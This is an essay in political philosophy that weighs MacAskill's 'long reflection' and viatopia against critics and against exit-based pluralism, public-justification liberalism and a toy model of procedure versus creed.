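The items on reflection and argument favor some moral views over others more than the rest of the items do. MacAskill writes that a good education keeps a teenager's options open, but Vicki Frost thought her daughter's reading class threatened the only option that mattered. In earlier interviews, MacAskill hoped to avoid such disputes by committing only to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as more empathy, more factual knowledge and more time. Much of that is uncontroversial, but people who think they learn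 what is right by obeying God would not regard 10,000 years of argument as progress.

Keeping a long reflection stable again raises the dilemma between rules that are easy to change and rules that are hard to change. In an interview summarised under the title *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of deliberating that allowed experiments. That fairly describes much of the Constitution, but not its clause protecting the slave trade until 1808.

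### What a long halt would do to people

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objected that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices in the same direction add up, within a few decades, to a change that is too hard to undo. For example, the world's cities were rebuilt around the car, though nobody decided in 1900 to do that. Governments need to stop a few exceptional events to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, but to prevent gradual change for centuries they would have to control ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks only a world government could do that.

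He also expects the halt to change what people value. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to think it proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it from ending. The reflection might then last for ever, causing the lock-in it was meant to avoid.

One reply is that most of human history was static compared with the last 250 years, and people put up with it. This is true, but no world authority was keeping their societies static. Another is that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future shaped by AI with alien goals. But Ord's plan is to deal with those dangers first, so they should no longer be the alternative when the reflection starts.

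Ord's relaxed version, in which people get on with their own projects, does not need a world government. However, those people would keep making small choices that together eliminate options. The strict version needs a world government, which could itself eliminate options. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time before an especially important decision. A moratorium on settling other stars would fit that description. It would be much more limited than a long reflection, but it may be the most valuable part of one.

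Even a single moratorium would be difficult to enforce. If 1,000 independent groups could each launch a settlement ship, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of breaking the ban in a given year, about one ship would leave every century, or about 100 over 10,000 years. Felix Stocker, another critic, doubts that a long reflection is feasible and that there is a single best future for it to find.

The pseudonymous writer Larks also objects that the halt would make people worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world suffer for it through war, hunger and commerce. Without those pressures, ideas may spread because they are pleasant to believe, because they signal loyalty or because they stigmatise doubters. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only by taking from each other, and moral argument would become a way to claim a larger share. Larks would prefer people to reflect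 while they grow richer and settle space, not beforehand.

The worry about shares is reasonable, though MacAskill has not clearly asked for an end to growth. The rest of the argument is less convincing. Competition tests beliefs about rifles and harvests much better than beliefs about who deserves to be free, and slave states survived it for thousands of years. Carrying on as usual also doesn't guarantee the competitive pressure Larks wants. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Hanson says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures once competed, whereas the world now has something close to a single rich culture that changes quickly with little to correct it. His main example is low fertility. If he is right, values are already drifting, and rejecting the long reflection does not by itself protect them.

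### The order of the arguments

Lukas Gloor argues in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that even people with unlimited time must choose how to reflect, and that their choices can affect what they conclude. He imagines a retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where a visitor could simulate her younger self to find out what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. The order may matter because people become more attached to their principles each time they make all their views consistent. Someone who first builds a consistent outlook around consent may later treat an argument about total happiness as a puzzle to explain away, though she might have built her outlook around that argument if she had met it first.

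The adviser cannot be wholly neutral either, because it has to choose how to word each argument. Someone who reflects alone may become lonely or strange, while someone who brings friends may drift towards their opinions. Gloor also points out that the mansion has no emergencies. Many people form their deepest commitments because others are suffering and need help now. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker who campaigned against slavery, formed his while his neighbours owned slaves. A society that waits until it is safe and comfortable before thinking about ethics may produce fewer people like him.

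Gloor thinks people who trust themselves to design a reflection are already relying on convictions, so they might reasonably form some convictions about ethics too. He doesn't conclude that reflection is useless.

In a whole society, whoever chooses the order of the arguments would have a great deal of influence. A partial remedy would be to let 100 societies consider the arguments in different orders. If 95 of them rejected slavery, the order probably did not matter much. If they split evenly over whether to create digital minds, more reflection of the same kind would not reveal which order was right. The societies would also have to stay apart for the comparison to work, so they could not point out each other's mistakes.

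Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes on this point, separately questions the common argument that humanity should first make sure it survives so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. He replies that if careful, modest and kind people control the future, most disasters have already been averted. The worst futures are more likely to result from something going wrong before such people are in control. He grants that keeping options open has some value, but it is greatest in futures that are already least likely to go badly.

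### Would people end up agreeing?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power, even under good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future valuable and act on it. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will start to aim at different things. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want a future of undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences might find that future nearly worthless.

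Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. The agreement we have may also be partly due to pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of federal pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

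The comparison with walking assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, but moral facts, if there are any, might do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such facts would make agreement more likely, but add that people could find them alien, and might then refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. For example, a man who suspects that ages of reflection would leave him with no reason to favour his wife over a stranger may still buy her a birthday present. If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why people who start with different moral views would end up with the same one. Even two strict utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that no one has yet had.

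MacAskill once said that if well-informed people still disagreed after a very long time, he would grow more doubtful that there is a fact for them to find. So a long reflection could teach people something even if it failed to unite them. He used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average, but now estimates 5% to 10%. If that scale is comparable to the one in his definition of viatopia, his estimate is far below the 50% that a viatopia requires.

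Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, familiar kind of life in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have all the others, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well between people who want to use the same resources differently. Two groups that each think everyone should worship their own god have little to offer each other, although either might trade with an environmentalist. Trade also makes extortion possible. A person who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their resources.

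The results of trade depend on what each side starts with and what happens if talks fail. In an early interview, MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among the 10 billion people then alive, at about 1,000 galaxies each, and letting them trade. That would be generous to everyone alive at the time, but anyone born later would depend on gifts. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that majority rule would not settle the matter fairly either, because a majority might ban something it cares little about but a minority values above everything else.

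### People who do not want to explore

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if one set of values is going to become permanent, it should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". He thought it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in openly, so that no group feels pressure to impose its values before others do.

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that promoting exploratory values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which requires tolerating people who are closed-minded and unwilling to take moral risks. He thinks MacAskill and his movement are presuming to act as humanity's legislators, at least in part, without the consent of the living or the unborn. He expects them to promote things many people find repugnant, such as human enhancement, and so to provoke indignation and resistance.

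MacAskill's promise of openness answers the fear that one party will secretly fix everyone's values, but it cannot reassure a community that regards endless exploration as the danger. Ord would let such a community stay out of the debate, but its members would still have to live with the conclusions. Schliesser predicts that people would resist the long reflection if someone tried to carry it out. He offers no evidence that they are resisting now on any scale, and most people have probably never heard of it. Still, his prediction is at least plausible, because the parents in Tennessee and Maryland went to court over a few schoolbooks.

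### Leaving instead of agreeing

People who do not agree might instead separate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a framework for utopia in which many communities each pursue their own ideal. Nobody may impose an ideal on others, but because anyone may leave, a community may have strict rules, including rules that a liberal state could not enforce. MacAskill counts this as a possible viatopia, along with the writer Scott Alexander's similar idea of an "Archipelago".

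Chandran Kukathas demands even less of communities in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he argues that our basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". He gives less weight to choosing one's own way of life. His good society is like a group of islands, each under its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. By this standard, a community that never encourages its members to question anything has done nothing wrong, so long as it lets them leave. Kukathas's view meets Schliesser's objection far better than the long reflection does, because closed-minded people need not pretend to be open-minded.

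It also relies heavily on the freedom to leave, which children can't use. Nozick admitted this difficulty. He thought someone must make sure children know about the alternatives, but recognised that their home communities might not want them to know. If an outside authority sends in teachers, it repeats the quarrel over Frost's reading class, but if it doesn't, a girl may grow up with a right to leave and no idea where she could go. When the Supreme Court excused Amish children from high school in 1972, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. Kukathas would accept some upbringings that outsiders think harmful, because he is more afraid of what a central power would do if it could correct them.

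Adults may find leaving difficult too. In the 1960s a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held all its property in common, expelled some members who had joined another church. The expelled members sued for a share of the colony's assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. Kukathas holds that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. The word "free" can be used that way, but this kind of freedom may not much help a man of 50 who has no savings and no home outside the colony.

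Someone must also ensure that communities let their members leave. Nozick gave that job to a central authority, which would need enough force to overrule any community and would therefore be worth capturing. The job would be harder if communities lived on separate planets, as Ord imagines, because a dissenter would need a ship to leave and the community might own all the ships. The right to leave would not help beings whose makers had designed them to stay. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could create digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. Such minds would not ask to leave even if their makers had wronged them.

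### Experiments in living

Separate communities might still discover things that a single worldwide debate would miss. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Optimization and its Discontents* makes this argument against saturationism, a different proposal of MacAskill's. Some theories of value imply that the best future would contain as many copies as possible of whichever life scores highest. MacAskill avoids this by supposing that similar lives add less and less value as their number grows. He pictures all possible experiences as a map, and the best future as the one that lights up the most of it.

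The essay objects that MacAskill still makes the old mistake of thinking that a theorist can derive the best future. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments in living" because he thought nobody could know in advance which way of life would suit which person. Traders, families and craftsmen each know things about their own lives and work that they cannot fully write down, so no planner can collect all of this knowledge. Popper added that people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. On this view, variety matters because it is how people find out what is worth wanting, whereas MacAskill treats it in his map as part of what makes a future good.

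This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have calculated the best future. It is weaker against viatopia, because MacAskill also denies that we know the destination. His book also recommends diverse societies and fairly free migration between them. But his definition still relies on an observer who can rank whole histories and place one at the 99.99th percentile. Someone persuaded by Popper would doubt that an observer today, however intelligent, could rank histories that include discoveries nobody has made yet.

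Experiments also need someone to interpret their results. MacAskill thinks that migration gives some evidence of which societies are better, because people tend to move to places they prefer. Larks points out that a society could attract migrants by living off its neighbours. Suppose one society is slightly more pleasant because its members have no children, and it fills its houses with people raised elsewhere. Counting migrants would make it look like the better model, although it could not exist without the societies they left. MacAskill also wants to stop any one society from growing powerful enough to conquer the rest, perhaps by limiting its population. If the most attractive society reached the limit, it would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show which society people preferred.

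Charbel Raphael, responding to MacAskill's essay, suggests combining local experiments with a budget for urgent problems and a shared culture that sets no destination. He admits that the shared culture is the hard part, since "shared values usually emerge from history, not design". Communities would need at least enough shared culture to agree on which experiments to forbid. The Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, and presumably it would not let a community keep slaves as an experiment. Mill mostly had in mind adults who try out a way of life for themselves, but the founders of a closed settlement would also be trying one out on their children and grandchildren, who might have no other life to compare it with.

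## If every procedure carries values, does steering by procedure still impose less?

Children in a closed settlement and children in an open town both grow up under rules that other people chose, and those rules affect what they come to value. But the children in the town can see how other people live and may join them later. People can easily forget this difference when they argue that, because every procedure carries values, a founder who chooses a procedure imposes as much as one who chooses a creed.

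That argument also needs the premise that imposition has no degrees. Without it, the critics have shown only that everyone who steers imposes something. Few people would accept that other kinds of partiality have no degrees. Every football referee probably notices some fouls more readily than others, but one who slightly favours the home side is less partial than one who took a bribe. Locke's rule of toleration wronged atheists, yet a Quaker was much freer under it than under a king who enforced a single church.

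A critic could object instead that procedures impose values less openly than creeds do. Pupils can see the creed on the classroom wall, but few voters notice when a chairman leaves an option off the list, and people can't resist what they don't notice. This is a good reason to distrust a founder who calls his rules neutral, but not to prefer a creed, because the founder could say which values his rules contain, as Patten does when he defends neutrality for the sake of fair opportunity.

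### Four measures of imposition

If imposition has degrees, four measures seem relevant to comparing them: how many ways of life remain possible, whether later people can undo the choice, whether people can leave, and whether those affected could accept the reasons for it. The table applies these measures to a founder deciding how to handle religion in his constitution.

| Arrangement | Ways of life still possible | Can later people undo it? | Can people leave? | Could dissenters accept the reasons? |
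|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent creed, closed borders | One | No | No | Only by coming to share the creed |
| Assembly with no limits | Those the majority allows | Yes, until a majority prevents it | If the majority allows it | Those who accept majority rule could |
| Assembly, with freedom of worship and exit protected for ever | Most, but not a state united by one faith | Not the protected freedoms | Yes | Most could, but not those who think God commands enforcement |

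The permanent creed does worse than the last arrangement on three of the four measures and no better on the fourth, so it imposes more, whatever weight one gives to each. The measures don't settle how to rank the two assemblies. Someone who fears persecution will want the protected freedoms, while someone who agrees with Jefferson will want later generations to be able to change everything.

The measures also carry values. To count ways of life, someone must decide whether Lutherans and Calvinists live in two ways or one. Counting also leaves out what each way of life is worth. Abolition ended the slaveholder's way of life, and nobody should regret that, though it opened many ways of life to the people he had owned. These disputes matter when two arrangements leave open a similar number of ways of life, but a creed that leaves only one open ranks last however they are counted.

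The fourth measure is the least precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places acceptability between consent and truth. If a reason were acceptable only to people who already agreed with it, one stubborn citizen could defeat any law. If every true reason were acceptable, the creed-writer could say that everybody has reason to accept his creed because it is true.

A low score may not console the people who lose. Vicki Frost thought that an even-handed reading class endangered her daughter's faith, and telling her that most ways of life remained open would not have helped. But she would presumably have objected even more to a school that taught a rival religion as the truth. Her case shows that an imposition can be milder than the alternatives and still be serious for someone.

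### The people who love paperclips

Carlsmith defends a liberalism based on boundaries, in which each person or group may run their own space as they like but may not invade anyone else's. He calls a wish about what other people do inside their own space a "meddling preference". A liberal may wish his neighbour listened to Mozart instead of watching bad television, but he does not enter the neighbour's home to make him do so.

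The test case comes from a stock example in AI safety, a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith separates the fear that such a machine would kill people and take their property from the fear that its values, not ours, would shape the future. To examine the second fear on its own, he imagines law-abiding people who fill their gardens with paperclips. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone.

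He then supposes that they are also cleverer, harder-working and better organised than everyone else. They grow rich through honest trades that benefit both sides, and within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Everybody knows they will keep respecting other people's rights. The rest of humanity will keep gardens enormous by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

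Such a group could start very small. Suppose the paperclip lovers own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. After about 160 years they own more than half. By then everyone else is about 23 times as rich as at the start, so nobody can complain of having become poorer.

Carlsmith thinks this outcome would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he does not think it resembles murder or theft, because distant galaxies do not belong to us. He compares it to a race between two countries to settle empty land. Other people are allowed to compete with the paperclip lovers for the galaxies, and presumably to try to interest them in something else, but not to attack them as if they were invaders. He adds that the more differences in values we allow to justify force, the more we are asking for either violence or uniformity.

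His liberalism therefore offers little help once the paperclip lovers own most things, because by its standards nobody has done anything wrong. He admits that basic liberal norms might permit a future without love, joy or even consciousness. To prevent that, people who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. On the four measures, the paperclip future imposes rather little. Other ways of life survive, people can leave, and both sides consented to each trade. It does badly only on whether later people can undo it. Showing that a procedure imposes less therefore doesn't show that it is better, since an arrangement can impose little on anyone and still turn out terribly.

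Carlsmith also denies that his liberalism is a "neutral arbiter". Someone must decide where the boundaries lie, for example whether wild animals own their territory, or whether a state may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor people who prefer staples. A rule for unclaimed galaxies would be especially partial. Letting whoever arrives first keep them would give them to the best-organised group. If each living person received an equal share instead, the paperclip lovers would start with galaxies only in proportion to their numbers, though they might still buy the rest.

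### When people disagree about procedures too

If the neighbours want to tax paperclips and the paperclip lovers call this theft, the two sides will need a procedure to settle the dispute. They may also disagree about the procedure, since the paperclip lovers might want judges to decide and the neighbours might want a vote.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, imagines a society whose members all take rights seriously but disagree about what rights people have. They can't simply agree to obey the legislature except when it violates rights, because they disagree about when it does. They need a procedure that both sides can regard as legitimate. Waldron accepts that they will disagree about procedures too. He has heard philosophers ask why, in that case, we shouldn't just take a stand on the original question, and the creed-writer could ask the same thing.

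Thomas Christiano presented this problem as a regress. If people need a higher procedure to settle every dispute about a procedure, they will never reach the last one. Waldron answers that Christiano has not shown the regress to be vicious. People have to use some procedure, so they have to think about which one, even if they disagree. Some reasons for choosing a procedure, such as fairness and having a voice, arise only because people disagree and someone must still decide. Anyone who simply returns to the original question ignores those reasons.

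The creed-writer faces the same regress. Believers disagree about what their creed requires, and then about whether a council, a bishop or each reader should interpret it. He needs a procedure as much as the founder of an assembly does, and has usually chosen one without defending it. The founder's choice still isn't neutral. In practice, such a regress often ends when someone with the power to start using a procedure does so, as Congress did when it chose the first voters of Kansas.

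Waldron divides the reasons for choosing a procedure into those about its likely results and those about who is entitled to decide. For example, a passenger on a bus may know better than a mother whether her child deserves punishment, but the mother is still entitled to decide. Raz held that only likely results matter when rights are at stake. Waldron thinks this leaves out the indignation people feel when others exclude them from a decision that binds them.

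People can defend a procedure by its likely results without assuming a particular answer. Aileen Kavanagh, whom Waldron quotes, points out that they can compare procedures by asking how each body makes its decisions and what influences those decisions. This partly answers the worry that people who do not know what is valuable cannot recognise a reliable way of finding out. But Raz noticed that the evidence can point both ways, because people with something at stake may judge in their own favour, while people with nothing at stake may not try hard to find out what is just. Both faults could affect the decisions people now alive will make about a distant future they will not live to see.

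### Does public justification pass its own test?

Some liberals hope to end the regress with the principle that the state may coerce people only when it can justify the coercion to every reasonable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes an objection from Steven Wall and others that reasonable people disagree about this principle too. The principle therefore fails its own test if it applies to itself, and if it doesn't, its defenders seem to have made an arbitrary exception for their own view.

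Wall later aimed a version of this objection at liberals such as Gaus, who let different citizens accept a law for different reasons. Billingham gives an example in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*. Becky supports a law that makes car owners pay for a device to reduce pollution. She thinks anyone who looked at the easily available evidence would find the benefits worth the cost. Colin accepts her principle but says she credits people with scientific beliefs they do not hold. If a law must pass everyone's test, hardly any law will pass. But if Becky relies on her own test, she seems to treat Colin the way a religious believer treats her when he enforces his scripture on her.

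Billingham answers that the principle requires Becky to respect Colin's values, not his theory of legitimacy. He compares it with the view that a law is legitimate if everyone consents to it. On that view, everyone must consent to the law, but not to the view itself. Similarly, there is a correct test of justification, and if Becky has found it, the law is legitimate even though Colin disagrees with the test.

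This makes the principle consistent, but others can give the same answer. Billingham imagines Denise, who believes that a respectable amount of good reasoning would turn everyone into a Christian, and that Christian laws therefore pass the test. He replies that she is wrong about what such reasoning would lead people to believe. He is surely right, but Becky now relies on being correct, just as Denise does. They still differ in how much each would impose if she were mistaken. Becky would have forced some people to buy a device they had no good reason to want, while Denise would have subjected everyone to the laws of one religion.

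In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, Estlund (1998) argues that liberals have to claim that their principle is true, because acceptance alone cannot support it. Suppose members of the Branch Davidians, a small religious sect, agree that political arguments may use only premises that all Branch Davidians accept. Their rule passes its own test, since it requires only their acceptance and they all accept it. A liberal rule that requires the acceptance of all reasonable citizens could at most pass its own test in the same way. To prefer the liberal rule, liberals must say it is true that reasonable citizens are the people whose acceptance matters.

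Estlund would claim truth for this principle alone, and would still require reasonable citizens to accept it. He also points out that if reasonable people rejected the principle, it would fail its own test and liberals could not use it in public argument, but it might still be true. Siscoe and Schaefer disagree with him, and think political liberalism can remain non-committal about truth. That may be possible for a citizen who only wants to get along with her neighbours, but it is harder for a founder, who has to tell people why they should obey his constitution instead of the sect's.

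A founder who follows Estlund does not necessarily impose less than the creed-writer, even though he asserts one moral principle rather than a whole religion. One principle can have large effects, because whoever defines "reasonable" decides whose objections count. The definition needs the same scrutiny as a creed, including whether later people could change it and what happens to those it leaves out.

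### How much must people share?

Hampshire hoped that people could share much less than this, only the practice of hearing both sides. According to Cohen, his reason was that people with different moralities agree on some great evils, including murder, starvation and enslavement, and can see that they need fair procedures to avoid them. Hampshire thought people could reasonably insist on being heard, but that it was fanatical to insist on winning.

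Cohen replies with an example. Suppose a country agrees on democratic procedures but not on religious freedom. The majority passes an amendment requiring everyone to worship on Sunday. Everyone may still vote, stand for office and campaign for repeal, so the procedure remains intact. But members of a religious minority believe that God has commanded them to worship on another day. Cohen asks how they could have consented to a procedure that might produce this result.

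Hampshire's side could answer that a divided country needs a fairer procedure, perhaps one that gives minorities a veto over laws about worship. Cohen says this "gives away the game". If that procedure is fairer because it protects worship, people must agree that worship deserves protection before they can agree on the procedure.

The minority might still consent if the only alternative were a civil war that it expected to lose. That would fit Hampshire's emphasis on avoiding great evils, though the peace might last only as long as the minority stayed weak. Cohen's example shows that protecting worship makes people more likely to agree on a procedure, and to do so more willingly, but not that they can never agree without that protection.

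Hampshire thought that slavery, absolute monarchy, unregulated factory labour, the denial of fair opportunities to women and the unlimited accumulation of fortunes were unjust in every society. He expected that no fair hearing could justify these practices once people realised they could be changed. Cohen observes that simple majority rule could approve any of them if enough voters supported it. To exclude them, Hampshire needs a hearing in which people must give reasons and some reasons do not count.

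Cohen thinks moral disagreement may reduce what people share, but will not neatly leave them agreeing about procedure and disagreeing about substance. He compares this to mathematics, where people who disagree about what counts as a proof will share fewer theorems, but will never share theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones. The comparison is only partly convincing. Citizens often argue about taxes for decades while accepting the same elections, so it still seems natural to think that people can agree on more about procedures than about results. Cohen grants that people tolerate bad results from fair procedures, but denies that fairness of procedure is therefore the only basic value they share.

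Cohen's argument works best for religious freedom and is weaker when he extends it to Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Cohen thinks this principle, like the vote, publicly recognises people as equals. But someone could accept equal votes for that reason and still think people should keep what they earn. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's general warning that "folding substance back into procedure" favours one controversial view of what respect requires. As Cohen adds values to a fair procedure, it protects people better, but fewer people will agree that it is fair.

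Cohen also suggests that democratic procedures may change what people believe. He cites Robert Dahl's impression that public opinion in stable democracies has moved towards treating everyone as an equal. Socialist parties, for example, began the 20th century as parties of industrial workers, but had to appeal to citizens in general because workers never became a majority. Dahl gives no mechanism, and opinion may have changed for other reasons. If he is right, though, a founder who creates an assembly is also pushing his descendants towards a belief in equality.

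### A toy model

None of this settles which approach is more likely to lead to a good outcome. A toy model with invented numbers helps show what the answer depends on. Suppose a founder who steers directly has a 20% chance of picking good values. A procedure has a 50% chance if nobody captures it and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of capture is *p*, the procedure's overall chance of success is 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, or 0.5 − 0.4*p*.

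| Chance of capture | Procedure picks well | Better choice if direct steering picks well 20% of the time | Better choice if it does so 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Procedure | Procedure |
| 25% | 40% | Procedure | Equal |
| 50% | 30% | Procedure | Direct steering |
| 75% | 20% | Equal | Direct steering |
| 100% | 10% | Direct steering | Direct steering |

With the first set of numbers, the procedure is better as long as the chance of capture is below 75%. If direct steering succeeds 40% of the time, the threshold falls to 25%. Each extra percentage point of success for direct steering lowers the threshold by 2.5 points, so the choice depends heavily on how much a founder trusts his own judgment, and the argument for procedures will persuade mainly founders who already doubt theirs. A confident founder in 1700 might have put his chance of being right at 95%, in which case,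 under this model, he should have written a creed.

The model also assumes that nobody can capture a creed, which Locke would have denied. Suppose the official church is as likely to be captured as the assembly, and that either one, once captured, succeeds only 10% of the time. The procedure then does better than direct steering whenever the chance of capture is below 100%, even if direct steering succeeds 40% of the time when the church is not captured. A founder who worries that a procedure will be captured should therefore ask whether his creed would be any safer.

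The chance to retry also strengthens the case for procedure. Suppose people can try again once if an uncaptured procedure fails, with the same 50% chance of success, while nobody can correct a creed. The uncaptured procedure then succeeds 75% of the time. The probability of capture at which procedure does no better than direct steering, which succeeds 40% of the time, rises from 25% to about 54%. The model also treats all bad results as equal, although a captured procedure that ends in permanent tyranny is much worse than one that leaves people with foolish taxes.

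Above all, the model leaves out legitimacy. It ranks a creed and an assembly equally if they have the same chance of success, although only the assembly lets later people take part in the decision. One could try to include legitimacy by giving an uncaptured procedure a bonus worth ten percentage points. If direct steering has a 40% chance of success and there are no second chances, the threshold would then rise from 25% to 40%. But a bonus treats the right to decide as a benefit that a good enough result could outweigh, whereas the mother on Waldron's bus keeps her right to decide even when a wiser passenger sits down beside her.
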